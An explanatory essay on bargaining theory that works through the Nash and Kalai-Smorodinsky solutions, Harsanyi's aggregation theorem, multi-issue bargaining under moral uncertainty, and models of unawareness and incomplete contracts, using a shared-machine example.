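# Bargaining When Agents Cannot Foresee Everything or Enforce Their Agreements

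## What does an idealised bargain assume, and how does it turn several agents into one?

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and game theory, deals with parties who could all gain by cooperating but want different things from it. An employer and a union may both prefer any wage within a certain range to a strike, yet disagree about which wage in that range to choose. Economists use the theory to predict which agreement such parties will reach, or to recommend one. The theory also provides a way to combine several parties' goals into one, so that a single decision-maker, such as a trustee or a joint committee, can act for all of them.

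The standard version of the theory makes two strong assumptions, that the parties can list in advance every situation they may face and that they will carry out whatever they agree. Actual contracts have gaps, and partners sometimes abandon them. How much this weakens the theory depends on which of its conclusions require the two assumptions, which is easiest to see in a small example where both hold.

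### The parts of a bargaining problem

Alice and Bob can share ten hours on a machine that neither may run without the other's consent. If they fail to agree, neither gets any hours. Alice's utility is the number of hours she gets. Bob's utility is the square root of his hours, so his first hour adds 1 to his utility and his fourth adds only 0.27.

Those numbers represent how strongly an agent prefers each outcome, as well as how it ranks them. A utility function also covers gambles over outcomes. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows how to build a utility function. The agent's best outcome gets a utility of 1 and its worst gets 0. To find the utility of an outcome in between, we compare it with a gamble between the best and the worst. Its utility is the chance of the best outcome at which the agent would be indifferent between the two. An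 expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. For Bob, a coin toss for all ten hours or none has a utility of half of √10, about 1.58, the same as 2.5 hours for certain. Alice would want 5 certain hours in place of the same toss, so economists would call Bob more risk-averse. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling all of Bob's numbers or adding 7 to each would describe the same preferences.

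Economists plot every possible agreement as a pair of utilities, one for each party, and call these points the feasible set. Here it contains every pair of non-negative utilities in which Alice's utility plus the square of Bob's is at most 10. Theorists usually assume the set is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. As Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, they assume this because the parties can agree to toss a coin between two agreements, which gives each party the average of its utilities from the two. The edge of the set where Alice and Bob use every hour is the Pareto frontier, which consists of the outcomes from which no party can gain unless another loses.

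The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. Either party can bring it about by refusing to agree, whereas every other point needs the consent of both. The disagreement point also affects the terms of any agreement they reach. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply bargaining theory to a person who is unsure which of several rival moral views is right. They observe that a party with little to gain from agreement has the stronger bargaining position.

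### The Nash solution

Alice and Bob could settle anywhere on the frontier. The best-known proposal, made by the mathematician John Nash in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If Alice gets *a* hours, that product is *a* × √(10 − *a*). Setting its derivative to zero gives *a* = 2(10 − *a*), so Alice gets 6.67 hours and Bob gets 3.33.

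Nash wrote down conditions that the outcome of a bargain between rational equals should meet, and proved that only one rule, maximising the product, meets them all. The usual modern list has four conditions.

- **Pareto optimality:** the parties do not stop at an agreement if another would be better for both. Alice and Bob leave no hour idle.
- **Symmetry:** if the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same utility.
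- **Scale invariance:** the units in which anyone measures utility make no difference. Doubling Bob's numbers doubles every product, so the best split stays where it was.
- **Contraction independence:** if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the parties stick with it. Should the machine's owner forbid Alice to take more than 8 hours, the split remains 6.67 to 3.33.

Nash's proof rescales both utilities so that the feasible point with the largest product of utilities lies at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could mix it with (1, 1) by lottery, and a mixture with a small enough share of the new point would have a product above 1. The whole feasible set therefore lies on or below the line where the utilities add up to 2, so Nash could enclose it in a square that has one side on that line and is symmetric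 between the two parties. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the only possible solution for the square. Since the original set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), contraction independence makes (1, 1) its solution too.

Contraction independence is the most disputed axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's list with a different set of four axioms and again obtained a unique solution. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. On the machine, Alice gets 6.18 hours, and an 8-hour cap on her would reduce this to 5.42, even though 6.18 is already below the cap. Whether ruling out hours she would not have received should reduce her share is a matter of judgement. Symmetry is open to dispute too. Without it, as Kıbrıs reports, Nash's remaining axioms permit a family of rules in which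 each party's gain has an exponent representing its bargaining power. Bob would need twice Alice's exponent to get an even split of the hours.

Bob gets so much less in the symmetric version because he is cautious about gambles. Kıbrıs works through a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country with utilities of the same shape, and the candidate likewise ends up with a third of the range. In general, under the Nash solution, a party does better as its opponent becomes more risk-averse. This is unappealing as a recommendation, since the agreed split contains no gamble, but it makes more sense as a prediction, because the bargaining itself could end with no deal. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models that risk directly. Each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises both the player's share and the chance of a breakdown. A player with the larger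 share has more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to be tough. Similar players end up with equal shares, and a more risk-averse player gets less. The model uses none of Nash's axioms, so its agreement with Nash on both points is some evidence that the direction of the result, if not the exact figure, does not depend on the axioms alone.

Changing the disagreement point also changes the split. If Alice had a fallback worth two hours to her, the same calculation would give her 7.33 hours and Bob 2.67.

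### From a bargain to a merged agent

Suppose that Alice and Bob hire a manager to divide the hours for them, and tell her to maximise Alice's utility plus some multiple of Bob's. The manager is a merged agent, a single decision-maker that acts for several parties under an agreement between them. The fixed multipliers on their utilities are called utility weights. Which multiple would make her choose the Nash split?

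An extra hour is always worth 1 to Alice. When Bob has *b* hours, a little more time is worth 1/(2√*b*) per hour to him. If the manager puts a weight *w* on Bob, she stops moving time between them when *w*/(2√*b*) equals 1, so *w* = 2√*b*. When Bob has 3.33 hours, *w* is 3.65. The table compares three things the manager might be told to maximise.

| Alice's hours | Bob's hours | Bob's utility | Product of gains | Plain sum | Alice + 3.65 × Bob |
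|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 11.18 | 7.24 | 13.16 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.00 | 12.00 | 8.00 | 13.30 |
| 6.67 | 3.33 | 1.83 | 12.17 | 8.49 | 13.33 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.73 | 12.12 | 8.73 | 13.32 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.41 | 11.31 | 9.41 | 13.16 |
| 9.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4.88 | 10.25 | 11.58 |

The product and the weighted sum peak at the same split. The plain sum peaks when Alice gets 9.75 hours and Bob gets 0.25.

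This result does not depend on the square root, because Nash's proof already contains the weighted sum. The proof divides each party's utility by its gain at the solution and then adds, which gives each party a weight inversely proportional to its gain. Here the ratio of gains is 6.67 to 1.83, which is 3.65 again. In Nash's own numerical example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects, and at the solution Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Weights of 1 for Bill and 12/5, or 2.4, for Jack reproduce the whole trade by giving each object to whoever values it more after the weighting. The ball, worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, goes to Jack because its weighted value to him is 2.4.

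A more general fact explains both cases. On a convex feasible set, every Pareto-efficient point maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, whatever bargaining rule selected it. The outcomes that both parties would prefer to such a point form a convex region, which does not overlap the feasible set because the point is efficient. Some straight line through the point therefore separates the feasible set from this preferred region. The line cannot slope upwards, or it would cut into the preferred region. So its equation has the form "weight × Alice's utility + weight × Bob's utility = constant", with no negative weight, and no feasible point lies above it. The slope of the frontier at the point fixes the ratio of the weights.

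This argument depends on convexity. If Alice and Bob had only three options, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) to them, and could not randomise, the third would be efficient. But no pair of weights would lead a manager to choose it, because one of the other two would always score higher. Tossing a coin between the first two would give each person an expected 0.5, so the third would no longer be efficient.

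The weights do not always single out one agreement. If Bob's utility were his hours, like Alice's, the frontier would be a straight line, and a manager with equal weights would be indifferent between every division of the ten hours. The Nash solution would still give them five each. Many different weights can also lead to the same agreement at an end of the frontier. With Bob's original utility, any weight on him of 6.32 or more gives him the whole machine. A weighted sum can thus reproduce a bargain, but the parties may have to write down how to break ties.

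Bob's weight of 3.65 depends on the units used to measure his utility, so it doesn't mean that he matters more than Alice. If those units were half as large, all his utility numbers would double and his weight would fall to 1.83, but nobody's hours would change.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

So far the weighted sum has been another way to describe an agreement the parties had already reached. The economist John Harsanyi arrived at it differently in his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He started with a group that has its own ranking and asked how that ranking must relate to its members' rankings.

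Greaves gives a modern statement of the assumptions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The group of people is fixed, and so is the set of outcomes, each specific enough to settle everything that matters to anyone. The members and the group all rank the same lotteries over those outcomes, so everybody works with the same probabilities. Each member's ranking and the group's ranking satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Under the Pareto condition, if every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also finds it strictly better, the group does too. These assumptions imply that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

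The central step in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof compares two coin tosses, which here can be for hours on the machine. In the first, heads gives Alice 6.67 hours and Bob 3.33, and tails gives both nothing. In the second, heads gives Alice 6.67 hours and Bob nothing, and tails gives Bob 3.33 hours and Alice nothing. Considering only their own hours, Alice and Bob are each indifferent between the tosses, because each has an even chance of the same share in both. By the Pareto condition, the group is indifferent too. If the group assigns zero value to both getting nothing, the value of serving both must equal the value of serving Alice alone plus the value of serving Bob alone. When Bob's hours do not change, the group must rank gambles as Alice does, so the value of serving Alice alone is a fixed multiple of her utility. The value of serving Bob alone is likewise a fixed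 multiple of his utility, and these two multiples are the weights.

The argument depends heavily on the independence axiom, the rule that mixing the same third gamble into two options does not change which one is preferred. The axiom is part of what allows the group to value a coin toss at the average of its two results, but some critics deny that a group's ranking has to obey it. The argument also depends on shared probabilities. If Alice and Bob disagreed about the odds, each could welcome a bet against the other even though no single estimate of the odds would make it attractive to both. Unanimous approval would then be a poorer guide to how the group should rank its options.

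Harsanyi wanted a foundation for utilitarian ethics, and Greaves's article deals with the long argument over whether utilities of this kind measure well-being. A merged agent doesn't need to settle that argument, since its task is to act on the parties' preferences. It does need weights, and the theorem barely constrains them. In the original version, the Pareto condition covered only cases where everybody is indifferent, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the weights then need not even be positive. The stronger condition makes them positive but doesn't restrict them further. In the machine example, it is compatible with leaving Bob a few minutes and with giving him all ten hours. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to a single AI system acting on behalf of many people. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a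 proposal to base such a system's goals on what people would want if they knew and understood more.) The post also specifies the weights only as "some set of scalars".

Bargaining is one way to set the weights. Nash's solution gives Bob a weight of 3.65, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives him 3.91. But these weights depend on the circumstances of the bargain. With Alice's two-hour fallback, Bob's weight would have been 3.27. A manager who keeps using 3.65 is applying the bargaining positions Alice and Bob held on the day they signed, which may change.

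### The two assumptions

Nash openly idealised his bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's tastes. Theorists have relaxed each of these assumptions in some way. The two assumptions that matter most for a lasting agreement are harder to notice because they are built into the diagram.

One assumption of an idealised bargain is that the bargainers have a complete list of future situations. A bargainer in Nash's model chooses between "anticipations", which combine certainty about some contingencies with probabilities for others. Nobody can attach a probability or a utility to a contingency that is not on the list. In Harsanyi's theorem, the same assumption appears as a fixed set of outcomes. If the list is incomplete, the feasible set is missing some points, and the frontier drawn around the rest may be wrong.

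The other assumption is that the parties will certainly carry out their agreement. Nash made it explicit in a sequel, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), where the parties settle on a joint plan, "an agreement that should be assumed to be enforceable". The 1950 paper also depends on it. Nash allowed a fair bargain to consist of a lottery over who gains, and such lotteries make the feasible set convex. But once the lottery is drawn, the loser has an incentive to break the agreement. Without enforcement, some of the points that made the set convex may not be available, and the argument that every efficient agreement maximises a weighted sum may fail.

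The first assumption can seem to fail in cases where it holds. Suppose Alice and Bob know that the machine breaks down in one week out of twenty. This is a known risk, so they can write a clause for it and use expected utility theory to work out how much the clause is worth. Now suppose the machine has forty parts, any of which may fail. The parties can describe every combination of failures, but there are more than a trillion, and nobody has time to work out the best division of hours for each. This is a computational limit, which a faster computer or a good rule of thumb would ease. An unforeseen situation is one that a party had not considered at all, rather than one it thought unlikely. If a software update lets the machine run two jobs at once, and neither Alice nor Bob had imagined this, more calculation over their old list would not have produced the missing clause. Either a computational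 limit or an unforeseen situation can leave the parties with an incomplete contract, an agreement with no terms for some situations that later arise.

Changes to a deal also come in two kinds. Renegotiation is changing an agreement with the consent of all parties, as when Alice and Bob meet after the update and divide the extra capacity. Reneging is breaking an agreement without the others' consent, as when Alice's job overruns and she keeps the machine through Bob's hours. Because renegotiation requires everyone's consent, each party must prefer the new terms to what it expects if it refuses. Reneging can leave the other party worse off than the original deal promised. A threat to renege can also lead to renegotiation. If Alice says she will pull out unless Bob gives up half an hour, and Bob consents, they have renegotiated, but he consented only because nothing would have made her keep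 the original terms.

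## What is lost when the parties bargain over one decision at a time?

Parties that settle each decision separately miss agreements in which each side yields on one matter to get its way on another. They can lose a lot this way even when they know about every decision ahead of them. This is the mildest failure of foresight, because the parties could have found the better agreement by discussing two known decisions together.

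Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a clear example, in which the bargainers are the moral theories that a person finds plausible. Each theory has an imaginary delegate who cares only about what that theory values. The person's credence in a theory, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be true, is the exponent on that delegate's gain in the Nash product. Equal credences give the ordinary Nash solution. The arithmetic would be the same for two real people.

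### Jenny's two choices

Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, which ranks acts by the total welfare they produce, and 50% in common-sense morality. The utilitarian delegate thinks it slightly better to kill one than to let two die, and cares far more that the money goes to extinction risk. The common-sense delegate slightly prefers to help the homeless, and cares far more that Jenny does not kill. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assign these utilities:

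| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian delegate | Common-sense delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction-risk work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction-risk work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Whatever Jenny does with the money, her decision about killing changes the utilitarian's utility by 1 and the common-sense delegate's by 19. The donation changes the utilitarian's utility by 19 and the common-sense delegate's by 1.

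Suppose the delegates bargain about the killing alone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set the disagreement point at the worst utility each party could get from any efficient option. If Jenny kills with probability *q*, the utilitarian gains *q* and the common-sense delegate gains 19(1 − *q*). The product of these gains, 19*q*(1 − *q*), is largest when *q* is one half, so Jenny should toss a fair coin. The 19 does not affect the answer because it multiplies every product equally. A separate bargain about the money also ends in a coin toss. Two tosses make the four rows of the table equally likely, and each delegate's column averages zero, so their expected utilities are (0, 0).

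When the delegates bargain over both choices at once, each one's worst efficient result is −10, so the second row gives each of them a gain of 19. The product of their gains is 361. A lottery that moves some probability from the second row to the first adds at most 1 to the utilitarian's gain and takes up to 19 from the other delegate's, so the product falls. It falls in the same way if they move probability towards the fourth row. The joint bargain therefore selects the compromise in the second row, worth (9, 9), in which Jenny lets two die and funds extinction-risk work.

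Compared with the coin tosses, each delegate gains 9.5 on the issue it cares about and gives up 0.5 on the other. Neither could propose this trade if they bargained over one issue at a time, because neither would have anything to offer in return.

Both delegates do better by trading even when Jenny's credences are unequal, as long as her credence in utilitarianism is between 5% and 95%. If that credence is *p*, each separate bargain gives the utilitarian delegate its way with probability *p*. At 90% credence, the two separate bargains are worth 8 to the utilitarian delegate and −8 to the other. The joint bargain still gives each of them 9, so it is better even for the delegate who would win each separate decision nine times out of ten.

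The joint bargain would still select the compromise if the delegates had a less bleak disagreement point, such as a coin toss over who makes both of Jenny's decisions, which is worth (0, 0).

Jenny's two separate bargains go wrong because they weight the delegates' utilities differently. Under the Nash solution, the weights are inversely proportional to the gains. In the bargain about killing, the utilitarian gains 0.5 and the other delegate gains 9.5, so a unit of the utilitarian's utility counts 19 times as much as a unit of the other's. In the bargain about money, the ratio is reversed. In the joint bargain, the weights are equal.

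### Why a usable rule should not depend on the grouping

Decision theorists call a model that covers only a few of a person's choices a small world. The grandest world would cover every choice she will ever face, and its options would be complete plans for her life. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that this model is the most fundamental, but nobody can use it, since even twenty yes-or-no decisions produce more than a million combined plans. To guide anyone, a theory therefore has to approximate the grand answer using small worlds. No one way of dividing a life into small worlds is uniquely correct, so the same method should work for many different divisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this requirement small-world consistency. The Nash solution violates it, since the answer it gives Jenny changes when she groups her decisions differently.

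Their main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a theory favours an act. Jenny would multiply each theory's number by her credence in it and add the results, giving a weighted sum like Harsanyi's. This method meets the requirement when the issues are separable, meaning that each party's utility is the sum of separate amounts, one for each issue. The weighted sum then also splits into one amount per issue, and Jenny can maximise each of them alone. With equal weights, killing the one gains 1 and loses 19, so she lets the two die. Funding extinction-risk work gains 19 and loses 1, so she funds it and reaches (9, 9) even though she considered one decision at a time.

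Bargaining over one decision at a time can give a worse result when utility is not separable, meaning that the value of one decision depends on another. Suppose Alice and Bob's manager divides ten machine hours between them in each of two weeks, with a weight of 3.65 on Bob. If she treats the weeks separately, she gives him 3.33 hours in each. But if Bob's utility is the square root of his total hours over the two weeks, the best plan gives him only 3.33 hours altogether. By treating the weeks separately, she overlooks that an hour in the second week is worth less to him once he has had some in the first.

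The weights must also stay the same from one issue to the next. Some philosophers would set them by rescaling each theory's scores so that all theories have the same range over the options at hand. If Jenny did this for the killing alone, the utilitarian's gap of 1 would count as much as the other delegate's gap of 19, and with equal credences the two options would tie. The same would happen with the donation. So a weighted sum passes the test only if Jenny uses some wider set of options to fix the exchange rate between the theories before she considers the particular case. The Nash solution was appealing partly because it needs no such rate.

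A theorem in *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* suggests that this is hard to avoid. The paper compares four procedures for bargaining over several issues. Among efficient and symmetric rules, only the equally weighted sum leads to the same outcome under all four. The Nash solution meets a narrower requirement. It leads to the same outcome whether the parties bargain over everything at once or one issue at a time, provided that no agreement takes effect until they have resolved every issue. The harm therefore comes from acting on the first agreement before reaching the second. Jenny's delegates could discuss the killing on Monday and the money on Tuesday without losing anything, as long as Monday's agreement stays provisional until they reach Tuesday's.

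### Kalai's step-by-step condition

Often the parties cannot keep everything provisional, and they want an interim deal to protect them if later talks collapse. For such cases, Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977 that the interim deal should not change the final outcome. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) states this condition for two feasible sets, a smaller one *S* inside a larger one *T*, with the same disagreement point *d*. The parties may solve the smaller problem first and use its solution as the disagreement point for the larger one. A bargaining rule *F* meets the condition if *F*(*T*, *d*) = *F*(*T*, *F*(*S*, *d*)).

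The Nash solution fails this condition on Alice and Bob's machine. Suppose at first they can share only five hours. They agree on 3.33 for Alice and 1.67 for Bob, which gives him a utility of 1.29. Then the full ten hours become available, and (3.33, 1.29) is the new disagreement point. Maximising the product of the gains from there gives Alice 6.07 hours and Bob 3.93. She would have had 6.67 if they had bargained over all ten hours from the start. Alice therefore has a reason to refuse the interim deal, even though it would protect her if the talks broke down. Rachmilevitch points out that parties may reject interim contracts for this reason.

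The rules that Kalai identified with his condition are the proportional solutions. Such a rule starts at the disagreement point and raises the parties' utilities in a fixed ratio until it reaches the frontier. If the parties stop partway and resume later, they continue along the same line and reach the same point. When the ratio is one to one, economists call the rule egalitarian. With five hours on the machine, it gives Alice and Bob a utility of 1.79 each. With ten hours, it gives them 2.70 each, whether or not they first stopped at 1.79. Alice then gets 2.70 hours and Bob gets 7.30. Proportional rules also meet a condition that Kalai called monotonicity, which means that nobody ends up worse off when new options appear and the disagreement point stays the same.

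The drawback of a proportional rule is that Alice and Bob must first agree how much of his utility equals one unit of hers. Doubling all of Bob's utility numbers doesn't change the Nash split, but the egalitarian split would then give Alice 4.63 hours instead of 2.70. Rachmilevitch's results imply that a rule must be proportional if it meets Kalai's condition, always gives every party some gain, responds smoothly to small changes in the feasible set, and ignores where each utility scale starts. Alice and Bob therefore can't avoid comparing their utilities by switching to another rule with these properties.

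How serious this loss is depends on how we interpret the utilities. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes the view that utilities only encode choices between gambles, which makes comparing them across people meaningless, from the view that they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Two firms that care only about profit can compare their gains in money, but Jenny's delegates have no obvious common unit. The Nash solution does not need one because it sets a new exchange rate between the utilities in every problem. Rachmilevitch recounts Lloyd Shapley's 1969 proof that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that both maximises the sum of the gains and equalises them under some rescaling of the utilities. The weights changed between Jenny's two choices because this rescaling differs from problem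 to problem.

Maximising a weighted sum of utilities trivially meets Kalai's condition if the rule ignores the disagreement point, but it may leave a party with less than the interim deal had already secured. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* studies a version that maximises the sum only over agreements that leave everyone at or above the disagreement point, which prevents this. That version meets a weakened form of Kalai's condition.

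Kalai's condition is also narrower than small-world consistency, and Jenny's case shows how much. If the delegates' utilities are comparable and the delegates apply the egalitarian rule to each choice separately, they equalise their gains in the bargain about killing only if Jenny kills with probability 95%. The utilitarian then gains 0.95, and the common-sense delegate gains 5% of 19, which is also 0.95. In the bargain about money, they give it to the homeless with probability 95%. Each delegate's expected utility is then −8.1, far worse than with the coin tosses. The delegate who cares more about an issue needs only a small chance of winning it to match the other's gain, so that delegate usually loses the issue.

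This is compatible with Kalai's condition because the second bargain in his set-up covers the whole larger set. The first agreement is only a fallback, which the parties can replace. If Jenny's delegates could reopen the question of killing when they bargained over the money, equal gains would lead them to (9, 9). But they cannot reopen it after she has killed someone.

### The grand bargain as an ideal

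Defenders of bargaining reply that bargaining over the grand world gives the right answer and that small worlds are a concession to our limits. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a student with 40% credence in a theory that puts existential risk first and 60% in one that puts poverty first. The student has money to give away and must choose between a career in AI safety research and one in international development. Two separate bargains would divide both the career and the donations 40 to 60, and a career split between the two fields is likely to go badly. A joint bargain could settle on one career and send much more of the money to the other cause. Plant grants that such planning is complicated, but notes that planning a life is complicated even for someone without moral doubts. Utilitarians make a similar defence when critics object that nobody can calculate the full effects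 of an act.

The reply does protect the ideal, since one can coherently hold that Jenny should do what a bargain over everything would recommend. But I don't think it meets the objection, which is about how she should act when she can think about only one decision. A convinced utilitarian loses nothing by considering the killing and the donation separately, as long as they are separable, and more careful calculation brings her closer to the right answer. Jenny's delegates, however, can calculate each small bargain perfectly and still end up at (0, 0). Combining a few decisions may not help them either. If they bargained jointly over two choices that were both like the killing, neither could offer a concession that mattered little to its own side, and they would do no better than by tossing coins.

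Plant's smaller example suggests a more practical method. Someone who is unsure whether eating meat is seriously wrong has to choose between meat and a salad. The delegate who sees little at stake could accept the salad and ask for something later, such as more charity work. The delegates can then trade across decisions without planning them all at once, provided the other delegate later returns the favour. But they need to decide how much charity work a meal is worth. If they use the same exchange rate across many decisions, they have in effect adopted fixed utility weights.

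Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, offer a rule called "decisionism" for how much to include in a bargain. Under this rule, a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Nobody can decide on a plan for the rest of her life, but Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices together, so she should take the (9, 9) compromise. The rule handles her case well but helps less when the decisions are too far apart for one plan to cover both. The delegates would then return to separate bargains and lose the trade, even though the moral stakes were the same. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what counts as being able to decide, and say only that they are cautiously optimistic.

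In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, partly because of small worlds. In the paper published in 2024, they call that comparison an open question.

The parties could also bargain once, over the weights, and then apply those weights to each decision as it comes. As long as lotteries are allowed, every efficient grand bargain has a set of weights that supports it. In Jenny's case the weights needn't be precise, since any ratio between 1 to 19 and 19 to 1 leads her to (9, 9), even if she takes the choices one at a time. A rough forecast of the decisions ahead would be enough to set the weights.

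The delegates still have to predict roughly which kinds of decision will arise. Suppose they settle on equal weights because they expect as many choices like the killing as like the donation, and then only donations come up. The utilitarian delegate gets its way every time, and the common-sense delegate never receives the concessions it expected. If they had known, they would have bargained over the donations alone and split the money evenly.

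## Can an agreement cover situations that nobody has thought of?

The delegates who faced only donations had forecast poorly, but they had considered both kinds of decision. A party may also face a situation it never considered. It then has no forecast to correct, and it agreed to its terms without asking what they would mean in that situation.

### Forty hours instead of ten

Alice and Bob told their manager to maximise Alice's utility plus 3.65 times Bob's, because those weights reproduce the Nash split of ten hours. Suppose a software update that neither of them had imagined then lets the machine run four jobs at once, so they have 40 hours of machine time to share. The manager still stops giving Bob time at 3.33 hours, because neither the weights nor the utilities have changed. All 30 extra hours go to Alice, who now has 36.67.

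A fresh Nash bargain over the 40 hours would keep the original two-to-one split, so Alice would get 26.67 hours and Bob 13.33. The manager would choose that split only if her weight on Bob were 7.30, twice what it is now.

Bob was not necessarily entitled to the ten hours he loses under the frozen weights. Suppose that Alice and Bob had known from the start that 10 hours and 40 hours were equally likely, and had bargained over a plan for both cases. Bob is risk-averse, so he would want the same number of hours in each. Alice cares only about her average, so she loses nothing by letting her own hours vary instead. If Bob gets *b* hours in either case, Alice expects 25 − *b*, and the product of their gains, (25 − *b*) × √*b*, is largest when *b* is 8.33. The table compares the three arrangements, with even odds on the two cases.

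| Arrangement | Bob's hours out of 10 | Bob's hours out of 40 | Alice's average hours | Bob's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 3.33 | 3.33 | 21.67 | 1.83 |
| Fresh bargain in each case | 3.33 | 13.33 | 16.67 | 2.74 |
| One bargain, both cases foreseen | 8.33 | 8.33 | 16.67 | 2.89 |

Fresh bargains give Bob an average of 8.33 hours, but because the amount varies, he values them only as much as a certain 7.5 hours. The foreseen bargain is better for him and no worse for Alice, so giving Bob a steady allowance is efficient insurance. The frozen weights also give him a steady allowance, and no other plan would be better for both of them.

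The frozen weights give Bob too small an allowance. If the parties had foreseen the 40-hour case, his steady allowance would have been a third of the hours they expected, or 3.33 plus ten times the probability of that case. At even odds, he would have bargained for five more hours than he has. He gave up any claim to the extra time and got nothing in return because neither of them knew he had a claim to trade.

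The accident could just as easily have hurt Alice. If the machine had yielded only three hours, the same weights would have given all three to Bob, while a fresh bargain would have given Alice two.

### Why an unforeseen situation is not an improbable one

Bob would have accepted an allowance of 3.33 hours if he had thought about the 40-hour case and given it no chance. But he had not thought about it, and *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) explains the difference. Someone who gives an event a probability of zero is certain that it will not happen and would bet everything she owns against it. Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation, so Bob had no view on whether the update would come.

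The usual formal model of knowledge cannot represent the state of never having thought of a possibility. It begins with a state space, a set of complete descriptions of how the world might be. An event is a set of these states, such as all those in which it rains, and an agent knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) takes an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who was planning to build a house and did not foresee that city regulations might rule out the driveway he wanted. He didn't know that the rules forbade it, and he didn't know that he didn't know, because the matter had never crossed his mind.

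Dekel and colleagues set three conditions that any notion of unawareness should meet.

- An agent who is unaware of an event does not know that it holds, and does not know that she does not know.
- An agent never knows that she is unaware of a particular event, though she may know that there is something she is unaware of.
- An agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

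Suppose that Bob is unaware of the update. By the third condition, he is also unaware that he is unaware of it. The first condition then implies that he does not know the statement "Bob does not know that he is unaware of the update." But the second condition makes that statement true in every state, and an agent in the standard model knows whatever is true in every state. This contradiction means that Bob cannot be unaware of the update, or of anything else.

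Dekel and colleagues then tried a much weaker requirement, under which an agent need only know trivial truths about things she is already aware of, such as that a statement implies itself. An agent who is unaware of one thing is still unaware of everything and knows nothing. They attribute this result to using the same states as both the modeller's descriptions of the world and the agent's own. If Bob has never considered the update, it should be neither true nor false in the possibilities he has in mind.

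*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) builds a model on that idea, using many state spaces ordered by how much can be described in each. The true state may lie in a rich space that includes the update, while the states Bob considers possible lie in a poorer space that omits it. In the model, people can be aware of different things, and one person can know that another has missed something.

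Heifetz and colleagues consider the sale of a firm currently worth 100 Taler. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit against the firm but not of an innovation that could raise its value. The buyer is aware of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. In the standard theory, rational people who know each other to be rational do not trade on differences of opinion alone, because an offer to sell suggests that the seller knows of a problem. Heifetz and colleagues show that such trade can take place when the parties are unaware of different things. The owner has only bad news in mind and the buyer only good news, so both may be pleased with the same price. Their acceptance of a deal is therefore weaker evidence that both will gain than it would be if they had the same list of possibilities.

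### Revising beliefs when the list grows

Suppose Alice and Bob hear of the update before they sign. They now have to fit a new possibility into their old beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot do this, since it only rules out existing possibilities as evidence comes in. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for updating beliefs when new possibilities are added.

In their model, a state assigns a consequence to every act available to the agent. Two acts and two possible consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states. If she discovers a third act, each of the original four states splits in two, giving eight. In both cases, the odds between the original states stay the same. The states added by a new consequence take probability from the old states in proportion, and when a new act splits a state, its two parts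 together keep that state's odds relative to the others. The rule rests mainly on the assumptions that the agent's attitude to risk does not change with the discovery and that she still ranks options the same way when they differ only in the old states.

If Alice and Bob first gave an ordinary ten-hour week a 95% chance and a breakdown a 5% chance, the odds were 19 to 1. If they then decide that the update has a 20% chance, the other two chances fall to 76% and 4%, which keeps the odds at 19 to 1. But the rule does not supply the 20%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that Bayesian theory does not supply anyone's starting probabilities either. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but Bob's allowance depends on the missing number. Leaving breakdowns aside, he should ask for 5.33 hours if the update has a 20% chance and 8.33 hours if it has a 50% chance.

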